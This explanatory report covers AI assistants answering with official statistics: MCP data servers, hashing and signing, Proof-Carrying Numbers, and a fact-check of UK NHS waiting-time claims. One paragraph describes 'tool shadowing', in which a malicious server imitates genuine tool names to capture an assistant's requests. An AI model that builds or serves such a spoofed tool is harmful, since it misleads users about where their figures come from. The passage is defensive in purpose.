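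Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, presents Google's server as a way to reduce hallucinations by basing answers on real statistics. It saves developers from connecting to each agency separately, but like FRED it republishes other producers' figures, so a revision may reach it late. The first version had to run on the user's own computer. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, explains that some high-security organisations therefore could not use it and that it was hard to serve many users, so Google began hosting it.

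The US Census Bureau moved more cautiously. Luke Keller, its chief innovation officer, said at a virtual panel covered by FedScoop that the bureau would start small and expand where it saw demand. He called MCP "one of many answers". In early 2026, the bureau's server was the only one in the US government's public collection of servers for open data.

### The right database and the wrong series

Gobin's slides start with a user's request for some indicators of US growth and inflation. They show 15 possible sources, from the BEA to Bloomberg, and 11 measures that might fit, including two versions of the consumer price index. A correct query needs one source and one measure, but the user hasn't specified either.

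Lageweg and colleagues tested how well models select data from Statistics Netherlands tables. They scored, from 0 to 1, the overlap between the data a query selected and the data it should have selected. On the English questions, GPT-6 scored 0.87 when the researchers supplied the right tables and 0.62 when it had to use tables found by a search.

Most wrong queries gave no sign of failure, because only 6.5% of the queries would not run and the rest returned something. When a query lacked a needed filter, such as the code for one industry, the model had usually used a wrong code instead. The four models also tended to make errors on the same questions. All four chose wrong codes on 45 of the 307 English questions that they all answered, and on 79 of the 294 Dutch ones. Asking a second model to confirm the first would therefore miss many of these errors.

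Even among queries that ran and selected exactly the right data, only 76% returned the right numbers, because a query can still add up or average the values incorrectly.

People make the same kind of mistake. One question in the first round of the Digital Corps trial asked which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The answer sheet lists Bradford, with 5,110, and Putnam, with 14,934 on the age-adjusted measure. The same sheet lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade, at a rate of 9.0%, which implies about 2.1 million adults. Miami-Dade would need a depression rate below 1% to have fewer cases than Putnam, where the rate was 25.3%. The testers had probably found the counties with the highest rates and then looked up their headcounts, so a model that answered "Miami-Dade" would have been marked wrong.

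### Questions that no dataset answers

Some questions have no answer in the database, because the agency never collected the data, has withdrawn them or keeps them confidential. Others rest on a false premise. Lageweg and colleagues give the example of asking which Dutch cities have more inhabitants than Amsterdam, the country's largest. Their benchmark has no such questions, so its scores don't measure whether a model would decline to answer them.

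The Digital Corps trial suggests that a server can make this problem worse. On the three questions its server didn't cover, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer, whereas without the server it had given none. Across both datasets, it declined to answer in only 3.4% of trials with a server. A temporary fault can have the same effect, since Claude's only incorrect answer on the 19 covered questions came when the congressional district endpoint was down.

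An agency can reduce the risk by having the server check coverage before the model requests a value. *data360 mcp* describes the World Bank's server for its Data360 collection, which lets the model name a country when it searches for an indicator. The reply shows whether the indicator covers that country and what the latest data are. The server could also return a plain message such as "no data for this area since 2019". Mendoza and colleagues suggest instructing models to decline questions outside a tool's scope and to point users to documentation, but they present these as research ideas, not proven remedies.

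### Unofficial servers

Anyone can build a server on top of a public API. The Digital Corps team found several unofficial ones for Census data and one for USAspending built without involving the agency. MCPBundles' *US Census Bureau MCP Server* sounds like the bureau's own product, but MCPBundles is a commercial company. The server covers more than 1,700 datasets, while the bureau's own server covers only part of its data. MCPBundles states in *Connect US Census Bureau to any MCP client in minutes* that it is not affiliated with the bureau.

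A third-party server may be accurate, but users may not realize that it is unofficial. data.public.lu's *Luxembourg MCP* (2026), an entry on Luxembourg's government data portal, describes an independent project that says it is not affiliated with the government and includes the official source address in every response. But the disclaimer is on a web page that users may read once or never, and the listing on a government site could itself suggest approval. An unofficial developer may also omit a rule that the agency's staff would know, such as the two-year lag in PLACES.

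None of these operators is pretending to be an agency, but a malicious operator could. Mendoza and colleagues describe "tool shadowing", in which an attacker publishes a server whose tools have the same names as genuine ones, so that an assistant sends its requests to the attacker. They recommend a central government register of tested servers, possibly on Data.gov, the federal data catalogue. Until such a register exists, the safest course is to copy a server's address from the agency's website.

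### Getting people connected

In the cases above, the user has to add the server before the assistant can use it. Setting up the earlier kind of server meant finding the code, running it locally and editing the assistant's settings, which Mendoza and colleagues consider impractical for the general public. A hosted address removes most of that work, but the user still has to know the server exists and where to paste the address. According to data.gouv.fr's *datagouv mcp*, ChatGPT allowed such connections only on paid plans.

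People who never hear of MCP will keep getting figures from web searches and the model's memory. In August 2025, ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to US federal websites. No comparable count is available for official servers, but their users are probably few and unusually technical. AI companies could change this by connecting their assistants to official servers by default, and agencies would do well to ask for that.

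### Exact figures "every time"

The IMF's claim is right about one step. If the software sends a valid query and displays the reply unchanged, the user sees a figure that is in the database. StatGPT's table shows the returned data directly, which is safer than having the model retype them. In a commercial assistant, the model normally writes the number itself, so a separate check is needed to make sure it matches the database's reply.

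The claim does not cover whether the figure answers the question, as the Japanese debt example shows. StatGPT can also search the web, and a number found there would not have the same backing as one from a database query. A sounder promise would be that every figure in the results table is a published one, shown with its series and source. There seems to be no independent test of how often StatGPT picks the right series, and the Dutch results are a reason to run one.

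### An agency's own chatbot or a commercial assistant

An agency that runs its own chatbot decides which sources the model may use, when the chatbot asks users to clarify and which warnings appear. For example, *Statistical Standards Chat* (IMF, 2025) describes the IMF's assistant for statistical manuals, which cites the exact paragraph, is set to avoid questions outside its subject and draws on a library of expert-approved answers. OpenAI or Google could design their chatbots in the same way, but an agency cannot require them to.

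An agency's control over an assistant does not guarantee good answers. Slides from BIS (2026) describe an assistant for SDMX documentation. Asked about data structure definitions, its basic version gave a wrong definition, followed by "No, it's not that" and a second attempt. An improved version gave a clean answer. An agency that offers a chatbot has to do this testing and pay the running costs, and it will get the blame for the model's mistakes.

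The larger drawback is limited reach. People who open a statistical office's website already know where official figures come from, while those who most need a reliable figure may ask the assistant on their phone. Connecting to commercial assistants could reach them, but the office would lose control over the wording. A server can return the office's name, the reference period and the revision status with each value, though the assistant may leave them out of its answer.

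An agency doesn't have to choose permanently between a hosted server and a chatbot, because both need a reliable API and well-described data. The World Bank publishes software that lets developers build its Data360 server into their own chatbots. For a small office, a hosted server with a few carefully documented tools is the better first project. Mendoza and colleagues found the PLACES server straightforward to build because the data were flat tables on a standard platform. USAspending took much more work, and they concluded that they should have grouped related requests into fewer tools. A chatbot makes more sense for an institution like the IMF, whose users need help choosing between similar series and are willing to visit a specialist site for it.

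## Proving where a displayed number came from

An assistant that fetches the right figure from a database can still change it while writing the answer. The World Bank's database gives the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. A reader may see it as 5.69%, 5.7%, 6% or something else, and a link to the World Bank beside it would look the same each time. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, cites an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave a model an altered drug dosage and the model sometimes "corrected" it.

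A figure's provenance is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. An agency can sign its data files so that anyone can detect later changes. The signature no longer helps once a model retypes a number, but the software that displays the answer can compare each number with the data the model received. This comparison can't show whether that data was authentic, so a complete proof needs both.

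### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. *Verifiable official statistics* (Rusev, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares this string to a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A reader who has the agency's hash can therefore check whether their copy matches the agency's file by computing its hash and comparing the two.

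Two copies of a file have the same hash only if they match byte for byte. Writing 5.7 as 5.70 changes the hash, and so does changing the spacing in a table. Rusev and colleagues therefore convert each SDMX file to a standard layout before hashing it, a step called canonicalisation.

A hash does not show who computed it, so someone who alters a file can compute a new hash and publish both. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys, one the agency keeps secret and one it publishes. Eustat's *Digital signature*, a definition from the Basque statistical office, describes how software hashes the document and then applies the secret key to the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that document and that key. They still need a reason to believe the key belongs to the agency, usually a certificate from an organisation that vouches for it.

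### Checking one cell of an eight-cell table

If an agency signs a whole table, a reader who wants one cell has to download everything to check it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, removes that need. Suppose a table gives 2024 growth for eight countries and the Philippines is in the third cell. The agency builds the tree as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

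1. It hashes each cell together with its metadata, which gives h₁ to h₈. The text of the third cell might be "GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, per cent, 5.69201612823412".
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. It pairs those results in the same way to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. It hashes the last two together to get a single value, the root, and signs it.

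A reader who wants to check the Philippine figure needs the cell, the signed root and three other hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The calculation is

h₃ = H(cell 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the signed root, the agency published that cell. Changing 5.69 to 6.69 would change h₃ and every value computed from it. The number of extra hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, so checking one cell in a table of a million takes only 20.

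The hashed text has to include the metadata as well as the value. If the agency hashed only the value, a fraudster could present the Philippines' 5.69% as Thailand's growth rate with a valid proof. The system that Rusev and colleagues built also puts one marker in front of single entries and another in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a piece of data. It hashes whole series, though they expect that it could easily be extended to hash single observations.

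They write that a fingerprint "reveals nothing about the contents", which is true of a long file but not of a single cell. A growth rate to one decimal place has perhaps a few hundred plausible values, so anyone could hash each in turn until one matched. An agency that published its cell hashes before the release time would be leaking the figures. It can prevent this by adding a random string to each cell before hashing.

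### What PROV, Verifiable Credentials and C2PA record

Several standards set out what a provenance record should contain. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes PROV and Verifiable Credentials, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes C2PA.

| Standard | What it records | For the Philippine figure |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | How something came about: what it derives from, which activity produced it, and who was responsible | A chatbot produced 5.69 by rounding a value from the World Bank's database |
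| W3C Verifiable Credentials | A statement that an issuer has signed about something | The World Bank published the file with this hash on this date |
| C2PA content credentials | Signed statements about how a media file was made and edited | A named program created this chart of Philippine growth, and another cropped it |

*ContextNest* (2026) describes PROV as a general data model for provenance. PROV does not require a signature, so a false provenance record can be as well formed as a true one. A Verifiable Credential, by contrast, proves who made a statement. Rusev and colleagues put one inside each SDMX file, so the file itself carries evidence of its publisher.

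C2PA is the only one of the three that readers are likely to have seen, as a small symbol on some images. A valid credential documents how someone produced the file but, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out, not whether the event shown took place. A chart with a valid credential can therefore still plot a wrong number. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent analysis of C2PA, found that the current specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals. It advises against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. Statistical agencies should probably wait before using it to label their charts.

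All of these records belong to a file or a dataset, and they do not transfer when someone copies a number out of it. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs the PDFs it distributes and tells users that the signature does not transfer with copied text. It also warns that some new files made from a signed PDF still show its Seal of Authenticity but no longer have the signature that proves authenticity.

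A language model that reads 5.69201612823412 in a signed file and repeats it loses the link to the file, as a person copying the text does, because it generates new characters. Readers are unlikely to notice that proof of where the number came from is missing, because numbers on a screen almost never have it.

### Whether agencies sign their figures

No statistical agency appears to sign individual figures for the public today. Existing efforts cover documents or whole datasets. Rusev and colleagues point out that SDMX has no built-in way to prove a file's origin.

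Statistics Austria signs official documents electronically and refers users to a public website that checks the signature. Eurostat has extended verification to datasets in a pilot on the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI). A blockchain is a ledger held by many computers at once, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. EBSI's *Official statistics that remain verifiable after download* explains that the ledger stores only the proof, not the data.

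Every day Eurostat adds the hashes of its latest datasets. Eurostat tells someone who has received a file to compute its hash, search for it on EBSI and confirm that Eurostat created the entry, since other organisations can write to the same ledger. The pilot's rules, set out in Eurostat's *Anchoring of datasets*, limit its use for checking a number in the news:

- It covers only complete datasets in particular formats and with particular settings. A table that a user has filtered to one country has no matching entry.
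- A dataset must have been stable for 23 hours, so a new figure is not covered on the day when most people quote it.
- A dataset's permanent web address always leads to the current version. The hash of an older version stays on the ledger after a revision, but a researcher can use it only if they kept the file.
- Each entry has the label "Unofficial pilot release".

The US government tried something similar on 28 August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *US Puts GDP Data on the Blockchain in Trump Crypto Push*, 2025). Officials downloaded the PDF of BEA's second-quarter GDP release, hashed it and posted the hash to nine public blockchains, in some cases along with the 3.3% growth rate. They told Bloomberg Law that this was an additional way of publishing the data, not a replacement.

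The US Department of Commerce's press release, *Department of Commerce Posts 2nd Quarter Gross Domestic Product to the Blockchain*, shows how little a hash protects. It gives GDP growth as 3.3% "in July 2025", although the figure covers April to June, so a reader could verify the PDF and still take the wrong reference period from the announcement. The published code stores the growth rate as a type of number that cannot be negative, so the same design could not record a contraction. The code also contains no instruction for changing the value, which will stay at 3.3% even if BEA revises its estimate.

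The BIS prototype is better designed for statistics, but it runs on a test network. Publishing a dataset took a median of 3 to 5 seconds, and verifying one took 1 to 2 seconds. The developers advertise "production-ready performance" on the software's page, *SDMx Blockchain Validator*, but they state in their paper that the timings describe a proof of concept under controlled conditions.

An ordinary signature that readers could check against a key on the agency's website would be enough for most of them. A blockchain adds a public date that the agency cannot alter. If an agency quietly replaced a published file and signed the new one, the original file's hash would still be on the ledger. Neither method shows whether a file is still current, so Rusev and colleagues recommend a public status service where users can check whether an entry has been withdrawn or replaced.

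### How Proof-Carrying Numbers work

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers for the last step, between the model and the screen. When a user asks a question, the software fetches data from a database, for example through an MCP server. Each figure comes back as a claim record:

⟨claim ID, indicator, entity, time, v*, unit, metadata⟩

The reference value is v*, and the metadata can include the dataset's version. In Solatorio's demonstration, the record for Philippine growth in 2024 had the ID 0328 and a v* of 5.69201612823412. The model is instructed to enclose every number it takes from the data in a tag that contains the record's ID.

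Before the answer appears, ordinary code in the program that draws the screen checks it. The model has no influence over this code. For each tag, the checker looks up the ID and compares the model's number with v*. If they match, the number is "verified" and gets a badge that shows details of the source when the reader hovers over it. If they don't match, the number is "flagged" and gets a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears as plain text.

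This is stricter than instructing a model to use only the data provided. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* explains that a model may not follow such an instruction. An accuracy score of 95% describes how the assistant usually performs, while the badge applies to the specific number the reader is looking at.

### The four matching rules

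Requiring an exact match would be too strict for most uses, because few people want growth rates to 14 decimal places. Each application, or the agency that supplies the data, chooses which of four rules to allow. Let v̂ be the number the model wrote, converted to the record's unit.

1. Exact: v̂ = v*.
2. Rounded to d decimal places: round_d(v̂) = round_d(v*).
3. Alias: v̂ · s = v* for some permitted scale s, such as 1,000 for "K".
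4. Tolerance: v* − m ≤ v̂ ≤ v* + m, where m is the larger of a fixed margin δ and a share ρ of the size of v*. The text must also include a permitted qualifier, such as "about".

A number passes if it satisfies any of the allowed rules. For the Philippines the results are:

| The model writes | Tag | Rule allowed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69201612823412 | Yes | Exact | Verified |
| 5.69 | Yes | Exact | Flagged |
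| 5.69 | Yes | Two decimal places | Verified |
| 5.7 | Yes | One decimal place | Verified |
| 6 | Yes | One decimal place | Flagged |
| 6 | Yes | Nearest whole number | Verified |
| 5.7 | No | Any | Bare |
| 6.0 | No | Any | Bare |

Solatorio's paper opens with "6%" in place of 5.7% as an example of numeric hallucination, but a tagged 6 gets a badge under the whole-number rule. Both judgments are defensible, and which one a reader sees depends on a setting they may never see.

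Large amounts show why the alias rule alone is of limited use. The Philippines' GDP in 2020 was $361,751,145,451.597, the value Solatorio uses to show the model how to tag a number. Most people would write "362 billion", but the alias rule rejects this because it does not exactly equal v*. "About 362 billion" would pass with a tolerance of 0.1%, because it differs from v* by only 0.07%.

### What the theorems guarantee

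Solatorio proves several properties, most of which follow directly from how the checker works:

- Soundness: if a number has the verified label, a record exists that it matches under the chosen rules.
- Completeness: if the model tags a number with a real record and the number matches, the checker will verify it.
- Fail-closed behaviour: a number with no tag, a non-existent ID or a failed match never gets the verified label.
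- Monotonicity: making the rules stricter can remove badges but never add one.
- Resistance to spoofing: the model cannot obtain the label by writing "verified" or a tick.
- Speed: the work grows in proportion to the number of figures in the answer, so it adds almost nothing to the waiting time.

These guarantees apply only to the label the program assigns. A model could still type a tick after a bare number, which the checker would ignore but a reader might take as a sign that the number was verified. The interface therefore needs a badge that ordinary text cannot imitate.

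The soundness theorem also does not support Solatorio's conclusion that no fabricated value can be marked as verified. An invented number passes if the model attaches a real ID and the value happens to satisfy the rule. The theorem also covers only a match with the record that the software received. If an unofficial server supplied 7.5% for the Philippines, a faithful copy of that figure would get a badge.

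A further theorem closes that gap by assuming that each record has a digital signature or a Merkle proof from the agency. The checker would then test the record as well as the number, and an altered record would fail unless someone had broken the cryptography or stolen the key. Most official statistics cannot be checked this way until agencies sign individual records. Even then, a false figure that an agency had published would pass.

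### Numbers the model does not tag

The checker depends on the model to tag its numbers. A correct figure that the model fails to tag looks the same as an invented one, and if this happens often, users will distrust the system or ignore the badges. If a model tags 90% of the numbers it takes from the data, and the omissions are independent, it will tag all the figures in a ten-figure answer only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

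Solatorio reports that early experiments, with instructions or light additional training, produced tags with "reasonable recall", but gives no figures. No one seems to have published a measurement since, although World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* provides open-source code in TypeScript and Python, and the bank has built the method into a chatbot for its development data. World Bank's *Data360 Chat*, a technical description from May 2026, lists the bank's staff as the intended users. Their conversations would be a good source for counting how many numbers go untagged.

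Calculated numbers are harder to check. The figure in "Growth was 0.2 points higher than the year before" appears in no record, so the checker has nothing to compare it with. Solatorio leaves this problem to future work, but suggests having the checker repeat the calculation from the underlying records.

### Loose rules and wrong sentences

Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. With whole-number rounding, any tagged value from 5.5 to just under 6.5 matches a record of 5.69. A model that wrote "6.4%" would get a badge for a figure 0.7 points too high, which no sensible rounding could produce. It would be safer to round only the record and require v̂ = round_d(v*), which accepts 6 and rejects 6.4.

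A fixed tolerance can let a figure with the wrong sign pass when the true value is near zero. BEA now puts US growth in the first quarter of 2025 at 0.1%. With a margin of 0.2 points, "about −0.1%" would pass, and the badge would appear beside a contraction that did not happen. A margin that works for inflation in Argentina is too wide for growth in a stagnant economy, so agencies have good reason to set the rules for their own series. Solatorio suggests this too, but acknowledges that an answer combining several agencies' figures would then follow several sets of rules.

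None of the four rules checks the words around the number. If the model wrote that Thailand grew by 5.69% and attached record 0328, which belongs to the Philippines, the figure would pass, and only a reader who hovered over the badge would see the mismatch. In a milder case from Solatorio's own demonstration, the model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", though nothing in the record it had received marked the value as a projection. Under the exact rule, the checker put a warning on the harmless rounding but could not detect the unsupported word "projected".

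A sentence can also be true and still mislead. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, describe an answer in which Google's Gemini reported that 31.30% of an online shop's users left between putting an item in the basket and starting to pay. The figure is a share of all South African mobile visitors, of whom 67.3% filled a basket and 36% went on to the checkout. Many readers would take it as a share of those who had filled a basket, but 46.5% of that group left (31.3 / 67.3). GovInsider's *Using MCPs to close the trust gap between LLMs and open data* similarly reports from pilots with open data portals that a system can cite the right dataset and still misread a unit or overstate what the data show.

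Law and colleagues address part of this problem by recording how the software calculated each figure. When a user hovers over 31.30%, a panel lists the filters and the two percentages that were subtracted to get it. This method works for calculated numbers, which Proof-Carrying Numbers don't yet cover, and it shows the denominator. The reader still has to look at the panel and understand it.

The software can also give a badge to an outdated figure. If it had stored the June record of US growth, it would still verify a tagged 2.1% today, so it should fetch the data again for each question.

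### How readers respond to the marks

Solatorio lists "overconfidence in scope" among the risks, meaning that readers may take a badge to mean the whole answer is right. The World Bank does not discourage this reading in *Data AI Chatbot*, its guide to the software behind Data360 Chat, where it promises "No more guessing whether a statistic is 'real'". A badge shows only that a number matches the retrieved data.

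The best evidence on readers comes from Law and colleagues, who ran two online experiments with 90 participants each. Participants judged data claims shown alone, with the program code behind them, or with the hover panel. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and participants tended to rate claims with the panel as more accurate than claims shown alone. In the second, some claims contained deliberate errors, and participants rated these as less accurate with the panel than with code or alone.

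These results are encouraging. The first experiment alone could have meant that any explanation makes people more trusting, but the second shows that the panel also helped them to doubt. The groups were small, though, with about 30 people for each version if the researchers divided them evenly. The claims concerned visits to a website, and the participants were there to judge accuracy, unlike someone glancing at an inflation rate on a phone. The panel also listed steps that readers could check, whereas they have to take a badge's tick on trust. No study seems to have tested the badges themselves on official statistics.

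Research on other kinds of label gives a reason to worry about numbers with no mark. The studies reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that warnings on disputed content have modest effects, which depend on the wording and on whether people trust the issuer. When only some items had a warning, people found the unmarked ones more credible, even after the researchers explained how the labelling worked.

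Proof-Carrying Numbers depend on readers treating an unmarked figure as uncertain, as Solatorio intends. But when an answer has a warning on one figure, a reader may assume that the unmarked figures passed. Verified badges in the same answer might counteract this, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Until someone does, an application would be safer labelling unmarked numbers visibly, for example as "not checked". C2PA has a similar unsolved problem. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that there is no guidance yet on displaying C2PA's different levels of security, and warns of misplaced trust without it.

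### Who answers for a verified number

A badge puts an agency's name beside a sentence that the agency did not write. Solatorio expects some data providers to hold back for fear of liability, and calls for rules that divide responsibility among providers, developers and AI companies. Rusev and colleagues hold that the publisher remains legally responsible for the correctness of its data, and that the technology certifies only what the publisher released and when.

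It is unclear who is responsible when the data are right but the sentence is wrong. The World Bank can avoid the question for now because it supplies both the data and the chatbot, but a national office whose figures appear in ChatGPT could not. The office could reduce its exposure by publishing its matching rules with the data and stating in its terms of use that a badge covers only the value, unit and period. It could also ask that the badge name the company that ran the check, so that readers who find a misleading sentence know to complain to the company that displayed it.

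## Checking a numerical claim made in public

Most figures in public debate come without a link or a badge. A politician quotes a number on television, and a fact-checker has to work out where it came from and whether it supports the sentence around it. The work usually follows this order:

1. Write down the exact claim, who made it and when.
2. Find the original series.
3. Match its definition, area and period to the claim.
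4. Check which vintage the speaker could have used and whether the agency has revised it.
5. Check the denominator and the baseline year.
6. Ask the speaker for the source, and ask the agency whether its data can support the claim.
7. Write the verdict.

It saves time to send the question to the speaker at the start, because a prompt answer shortens the search for the series.

### Two-year waits in Scotland and England

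The Office for Statistics Regulation's statement *Understanding NHS planned care waiting times statistics across the UK* (2026) covers two claims made on 12 April 2026, during the Scottish and Welsh election campaigns. The UK health secretary said that the number of patients waiting over two years for treatment was "almost 30 times higher in Scotland than in England". In a television debate, the Scottish Labour leader gave the numbers as 5,000 in Scotland and 300 in England, a country "ten times the size".

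Both men spoke of patients or people, and the health secretary compared two counts. "Thirty times more likely" would be a different claim, about each person's risk, and checking it would require the sizes of the two populations.

The English figure comes from the monthly waiting times that NHS England publishes, and the Scottish one from the monthly release by Public Health Scotland, the country's public health agency. Neither release contains the number 30. A checker has to rebuild it from waits of more than 104 weeks:

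| Waits over two years | End of January 2026 | End of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, first outpatient appointment | 2,728 | 2,159 |
| Scotland, inpatient or day case treatment | 3,605 | 3,132 |
| Scotland, the two lists added together | 6,333 | 5,291 |
| England, referral to treatment | 200 | 189 |
| Scottish total divided by English total | 32 | 28 |

The February figures come from Public Health Scotland (2026) and NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data* (2026). The Scottish values for January can be calculated from the monthly decreases in the Public Health Scotland release, and Simons (2026) reported the English one in *NHS wait lists drops to 7.2 million after another fall*. "Almost 30" is a fair description of the result of the division. The Scottish Labour leader's figure of 300 matches neither month, and it made the gap look smaller than the published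 figures do.

The comparison fails because England and Scotland define waiting times differently. In England, the clock runs from a patient's referral until treatment starts. Scotland publishes separate waits for each stage. The outpatient clock runs from referral to the first appointment, and the inpatient clock starts only when doctor and patient agree on admission. Suppose a patient waits 14 months for an appointment and another 14 months for an operation. In England that could be a single wait of more than two years, but neither Scottish list would show a wait that long. The rules for pausing or resetting the clock also differ. In Scotland, for example, missing an agreed appointment can reset it.

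The health secretary's total also comes from adding two lists that Public Health Scotland tells users not to add together. A minister had done the same in an earlier post, which put two-year waits at over 12,000 in Scotland and 168 in England. Writing for the regulator, Young (2026) explained in *Letter from Penny Young to Michael Shanks MP* that one person could be on both lists.

That overlap can be estimated for waits of all lengths. Public Health Scotland puts 449,153 people on the outpatient list, 151,431 on the inpatient list and 578,804 on at least one, so about 21,800 people, or 4%, are on both. People can also have several waits on the same list. In total, the two lists contain 651,145 waits, 12% more than the number of people. The overlap among two-year waits may be different, but double counting on this scale would reduce a multiple of 28 only slightly. The different clocks are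 a more serious problem, and they could push the Scottish number in either direction.

Checking the period a figure covers can also reveal errors. In the same television debate, two party leaders said that about 800,000 Scots were waiting for treatment. Full Fact's *Are 800,000 Scottish people waiting for NHS treatment?* (2026) traced the figure to a sum of hospital waits from December 2025 and waits for diagnostic tests from the previous September. Using December figures for both gives 797,721, so mixing the dates made little difference. The larger error was treating the number of waits as the number of people waiting.

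The choice of data release made little difference to the two-year claim. On 12 April the latest English figure was 200, for January, because NHS England did not publish February's 189 until 16 April. Dividing Scotland's February total by 200 gives 26. The next release from Public Health Scotland (2026) reported 2,500 inpatient waits over two years, "a decrease of 551", which implies that February's figure had been revised from 3,132 to 3,051. After that revision, Scotland's February total is still about 28 times England's.

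Dividing by population widens the gap. Scotland has about 5.5 million people and England about 57.7 million, so the rates are roughly 95 two-year waits per 100,000 people in Scotland and 0.35 in England, a ratio of more than 270. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, had earlier examined a Scottish Labour claim that such waits were 800 times more common in Scotland. It reproduced the calculation, got 864, and rated the claim "Mostly True".

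Multiples like these are unstable because the English number is so small. The earlier figures of 12,000 and 168 gave a multiple of 71, but a few months later it was 28, mostly because Scotland's long waits had fallen. The choice of baseline also matters when describing that fall, because Public Health Scotland changed how it calculates waits, and its figures on long waits are directly comparable only from 31 July 2025.

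The last step before reaching a verdict is to check what the speaker and the agencies say about the figures. Shanks, the minister behind the earlier post, confirmed his sources only after the regulator looked into it. Young (2026) had no confirmed source for a claim that more people had been waiting over two years for surgery in Edinburgh than in all of England, and had to assume which statistics the speaker meant (*Letter from Penny Young to Michael Marra MSP*). ONS (2024), working with health bodies from all four nations, had already explained that England and Wales can be broadly compared once Wales's figures exclude treatment that no consultant leads. On that basis, there were 21.6 open cases per 100 people in Wales and 13.0 in England in March 2024. There is no equivalent adjustment for Scotland, whose trends are best compared with Northern Ireland's.

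A fair verdict on the health secretary's claim might read: "Official figures show about 5,300 waits of over two years in Scotland and 189 in England at the end of February 2026. They count waits rather than patients, and the two countries measure waiting time differently, so they cannot support a figure of 30 times." Simply calling the claim false would also mislead, because the published differences in method don't look large enough to explain the whole gap, though no one seems to have measured their effect. The Ferret's rating gives more weight to the arithmetic than the regulator does. The regulator, which emphasises the definitions, has the better case on the multiple, but The Ferret is probably right that two-year waits are much more widespread in Scotland.

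### When a true number misleads

Suppose a city recorded 5,000 burglaries in 2020 and 5,200 in 2025. A councillor can truthfully say that burglary rose by 4%. Over the same period the population grew from 500,000 to 540,000, or 8%, so burglaries per 100,000 people fell from 1,000 to 963:

(1 + change in count) / (1 + change in population) − 1 = 1.04 / 1.08 − 1 = −3.7%

The number of crimes is the right figure for a police chief planning next year's shifts, but a resident wondering whether the city has become more dangerous needs the crime rate.

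The choice of starting date can reverse an apparent trend. In February 2026, 62.6% of waits on England's waiting list were within the 18-week target, according to NHS England. A minister could correctly say that this was up 3.4 percentage points in a year, and an opponent could correctly say that it was down 17 points since March 2020. A checker should give both comparisons and ask whether the speaker had a reason for choosing the starting date other than the result it produces.

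A denominator can also include people the claim cannot apply to. In November 2026, Labour's deputy leader suggested that people on NHS waiting lists were unable to work properly. Full Fact's *Not everyone on NHS waiting lists is ‘not able to work properly’* (2026) pointed out that many of them are not of working age, and that only a minority of adults on waiting lists in a survey said their work was affected.

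A correct figure can still lead people to assume the wrong cause. England's hospital waiting list shrank by 184,945 cases in the year to February 2026, but this does not show that hospitals treated more patients than joined the list. In February alone they recorded 1,747,178 new cases and 1,516,632 completed ones, yet the total stayed at roughly 7.2 million. Most of the difference, about 230,000 cases, must have left the list in ways the returns do not capture, which NHS England calls unreported removals. The Office for Statistics Regulation has acknowledged that the published statistics do not fully explain what drives changes in the list.

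### What software can do

Software can do parts of this work. A classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled picks out those worth checking, such as "waits have doubled since 2019", from those that aren't, such as "our nurses deserve better". Software can also recognise a claim that someone has already checked. It turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for close matches among claims already checked.

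Matching statistical claims to fact-checks by meaning is risky. "Two-year waits are 800 times more common in Scotland" and "two-year waits are 30 times higher in Scotland" have similar meanings, but one divides by population and the other does not. If a system attached The Ferret's "Mostly True" to the second claim, the verdict would refer to a different calculation.

Next, the software retrieves the official value, through an API or an MCP server where the agency has one. Ordinary code is better than a language model for the final comparison. *RAGShield* (2026), a system for detecting altered figures in government documents, uses fixed patterns to extract amounts and rules to compare them, because a model may miss the difference between $15,500 in one passage and $15,000 in another.

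Someone still has to choose the tolerance. If "almost 30" means within 10% of 30, the health secretary's claim passes with February data for both countries (28.0) but fails with the figures available on the day he made it (26.5).

Full Fact's tools mainly do the first two jobs. They transcribe broadcasts, collect news articles and social media posts, label claims by type and alert staff when a previously checked claim reappears. Fact-checkers in other countries also use them. People still decide what to check, contact the speaker and write the verdict. This division of labour suits the waiting times case because software could have found all three versions of the claim within minutes but would have had trouble with the two clocks.

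### Accuracy on research benchmarks

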